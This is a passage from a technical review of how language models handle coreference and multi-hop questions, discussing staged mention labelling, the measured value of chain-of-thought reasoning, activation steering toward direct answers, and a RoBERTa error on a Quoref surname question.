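Even mention linking can become easier when a model does it in stages. In *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2025), models had to copy out a document and label every mention in it. When they did this in one go, they often added words that weren't in the document. Counting these failures lowered the coreference score from about 89 to 59. Having the models label one mention at a time, and put each label into the text before moving on, eliminated the added words. However, much of this gain came from keeping the output in order, not from better judgement about who a pronoun refers to.

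Each written step can also introduce a mistake, and *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (2026) points out that this risk compounds with every hop. Writing out the steps therefore helps only if the whole chain is right more often than the model's direct answers. Models can also take unnecessary steps, an error that *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) calls "overhopping".

### What written reasoning adds

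Ariel and colleagues measured a very small gain from chain of thought on HotpotQA. This agrees with *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which concluded that chain of thought helps mainly on mathematics and symbolic reasoning.

The measured benefit of chain of thought depends heavily on what counts as a direct answer. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on competition mathematics with its reasoning mode off. Chain of thought added 2.7 points over answers where they only asked the model not to show its working, because it often showed it anyway. It added 16.0 points over answers that they started for the model and cut off after at most 16 tokens. On HotpotQA they allowed 64 tokens because some answers are long names, which leaves some room for a short written step.

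Written reasoning seems to help more when a model has to recall the facts from training, as the models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned on invented people did. It seems to help less when the facts are in the text, as they mostly are in Quoref. For Quoref's common-sense questions, the model has to find the people in the passage and supply the rule itself, so we expect written reasoning to help more on these than on the rest of Quoref. Comparisons of one model's Quoref scores with and without written reasoning are hard to find, and a total score would mostly reflect the other questions.

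Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested whether a model needs the written steps. They took internal vectors from a model's chain of thought and inserted each into a run where the model had to answer directly. From the vectors that led to the right answer and those that did not, they calculated a direction for each question. They then rotated the model's last vector towards that direction before the model began to answer. The table gives mean accuracy over 25 tasks.

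| Model | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Direct answer after rotation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 46 | 69 | 85 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 52 | 77 | 86 |

The rotated models used about a tenth as many tokens as chain of thought. In many cases they could evidently produce the right answer without writing out the steps if they started from a suitable internal state. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues similarly corrected some two-hop answers by moving a vector to an earlier layer.

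The 85 and 86 percent figures are an upper limit that a user could not reach, because calculating the direction required knowing which vectors led to the right answer. Choosing vectors this way may pass some information about the answer to the model. The result would be more convincing if a direction calculated from some questions also worked on others.

### Which remedies would fix the Beyoncé question?

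RoBERTa answered "Beyoncé" when asked for the last name of the person who went on a career hiatus. Remedies for mention linking would probably not have changed this, because the model had already found the right person. It made the error with the attention bonus in place, although NeuralCoref had failed to link "her" to Beyoncé. Perfect links might even have made "Beyoncé" more likely, because the only "Knowles" in the part of the passage that Huang and colleagues print belongs to her father, who is in a different cluster. Huang and colleagues conclude that adding coreference information cannot fix this type of error.

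Highlighting the steps could help a little if a crowdworker marked the father's name as needed to reach the answer. A model with built-in steps could answer the question if someone had designed a step for surnames, but the next question might need a different step.

Written reasoning looks the most likely to work, though perhaps not in the way Huang and colleagues describe. They expect the model to identify the father and apply the custom that children share his surname. But a model that first writes "The person is Beyoncé" only has to complete "Her last name is", and it probably learned "Beyoncé Knowles" in pretraining, so it could answer correctly without using the father. Restating what the question asks for would also make the word "last" harder to overlook.

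RoBERTa can't write out intermediate steps, but researchers could imitate them with two questions. They would first ask "Who went on a career hiatus?", then put the model's answer into a second question, "What is Beyoncé's last name?" If RoBERTa answered "Knowles", it could do both steps but had failed to connect them, so written steps would be the right remedy. If it answered "Beyoncé" again, the trouble would lie in the surname step. Its training on Quoref may have taught it to return the name of the person in the question, in which case it would need practice with other kinds of question more than extra steps.
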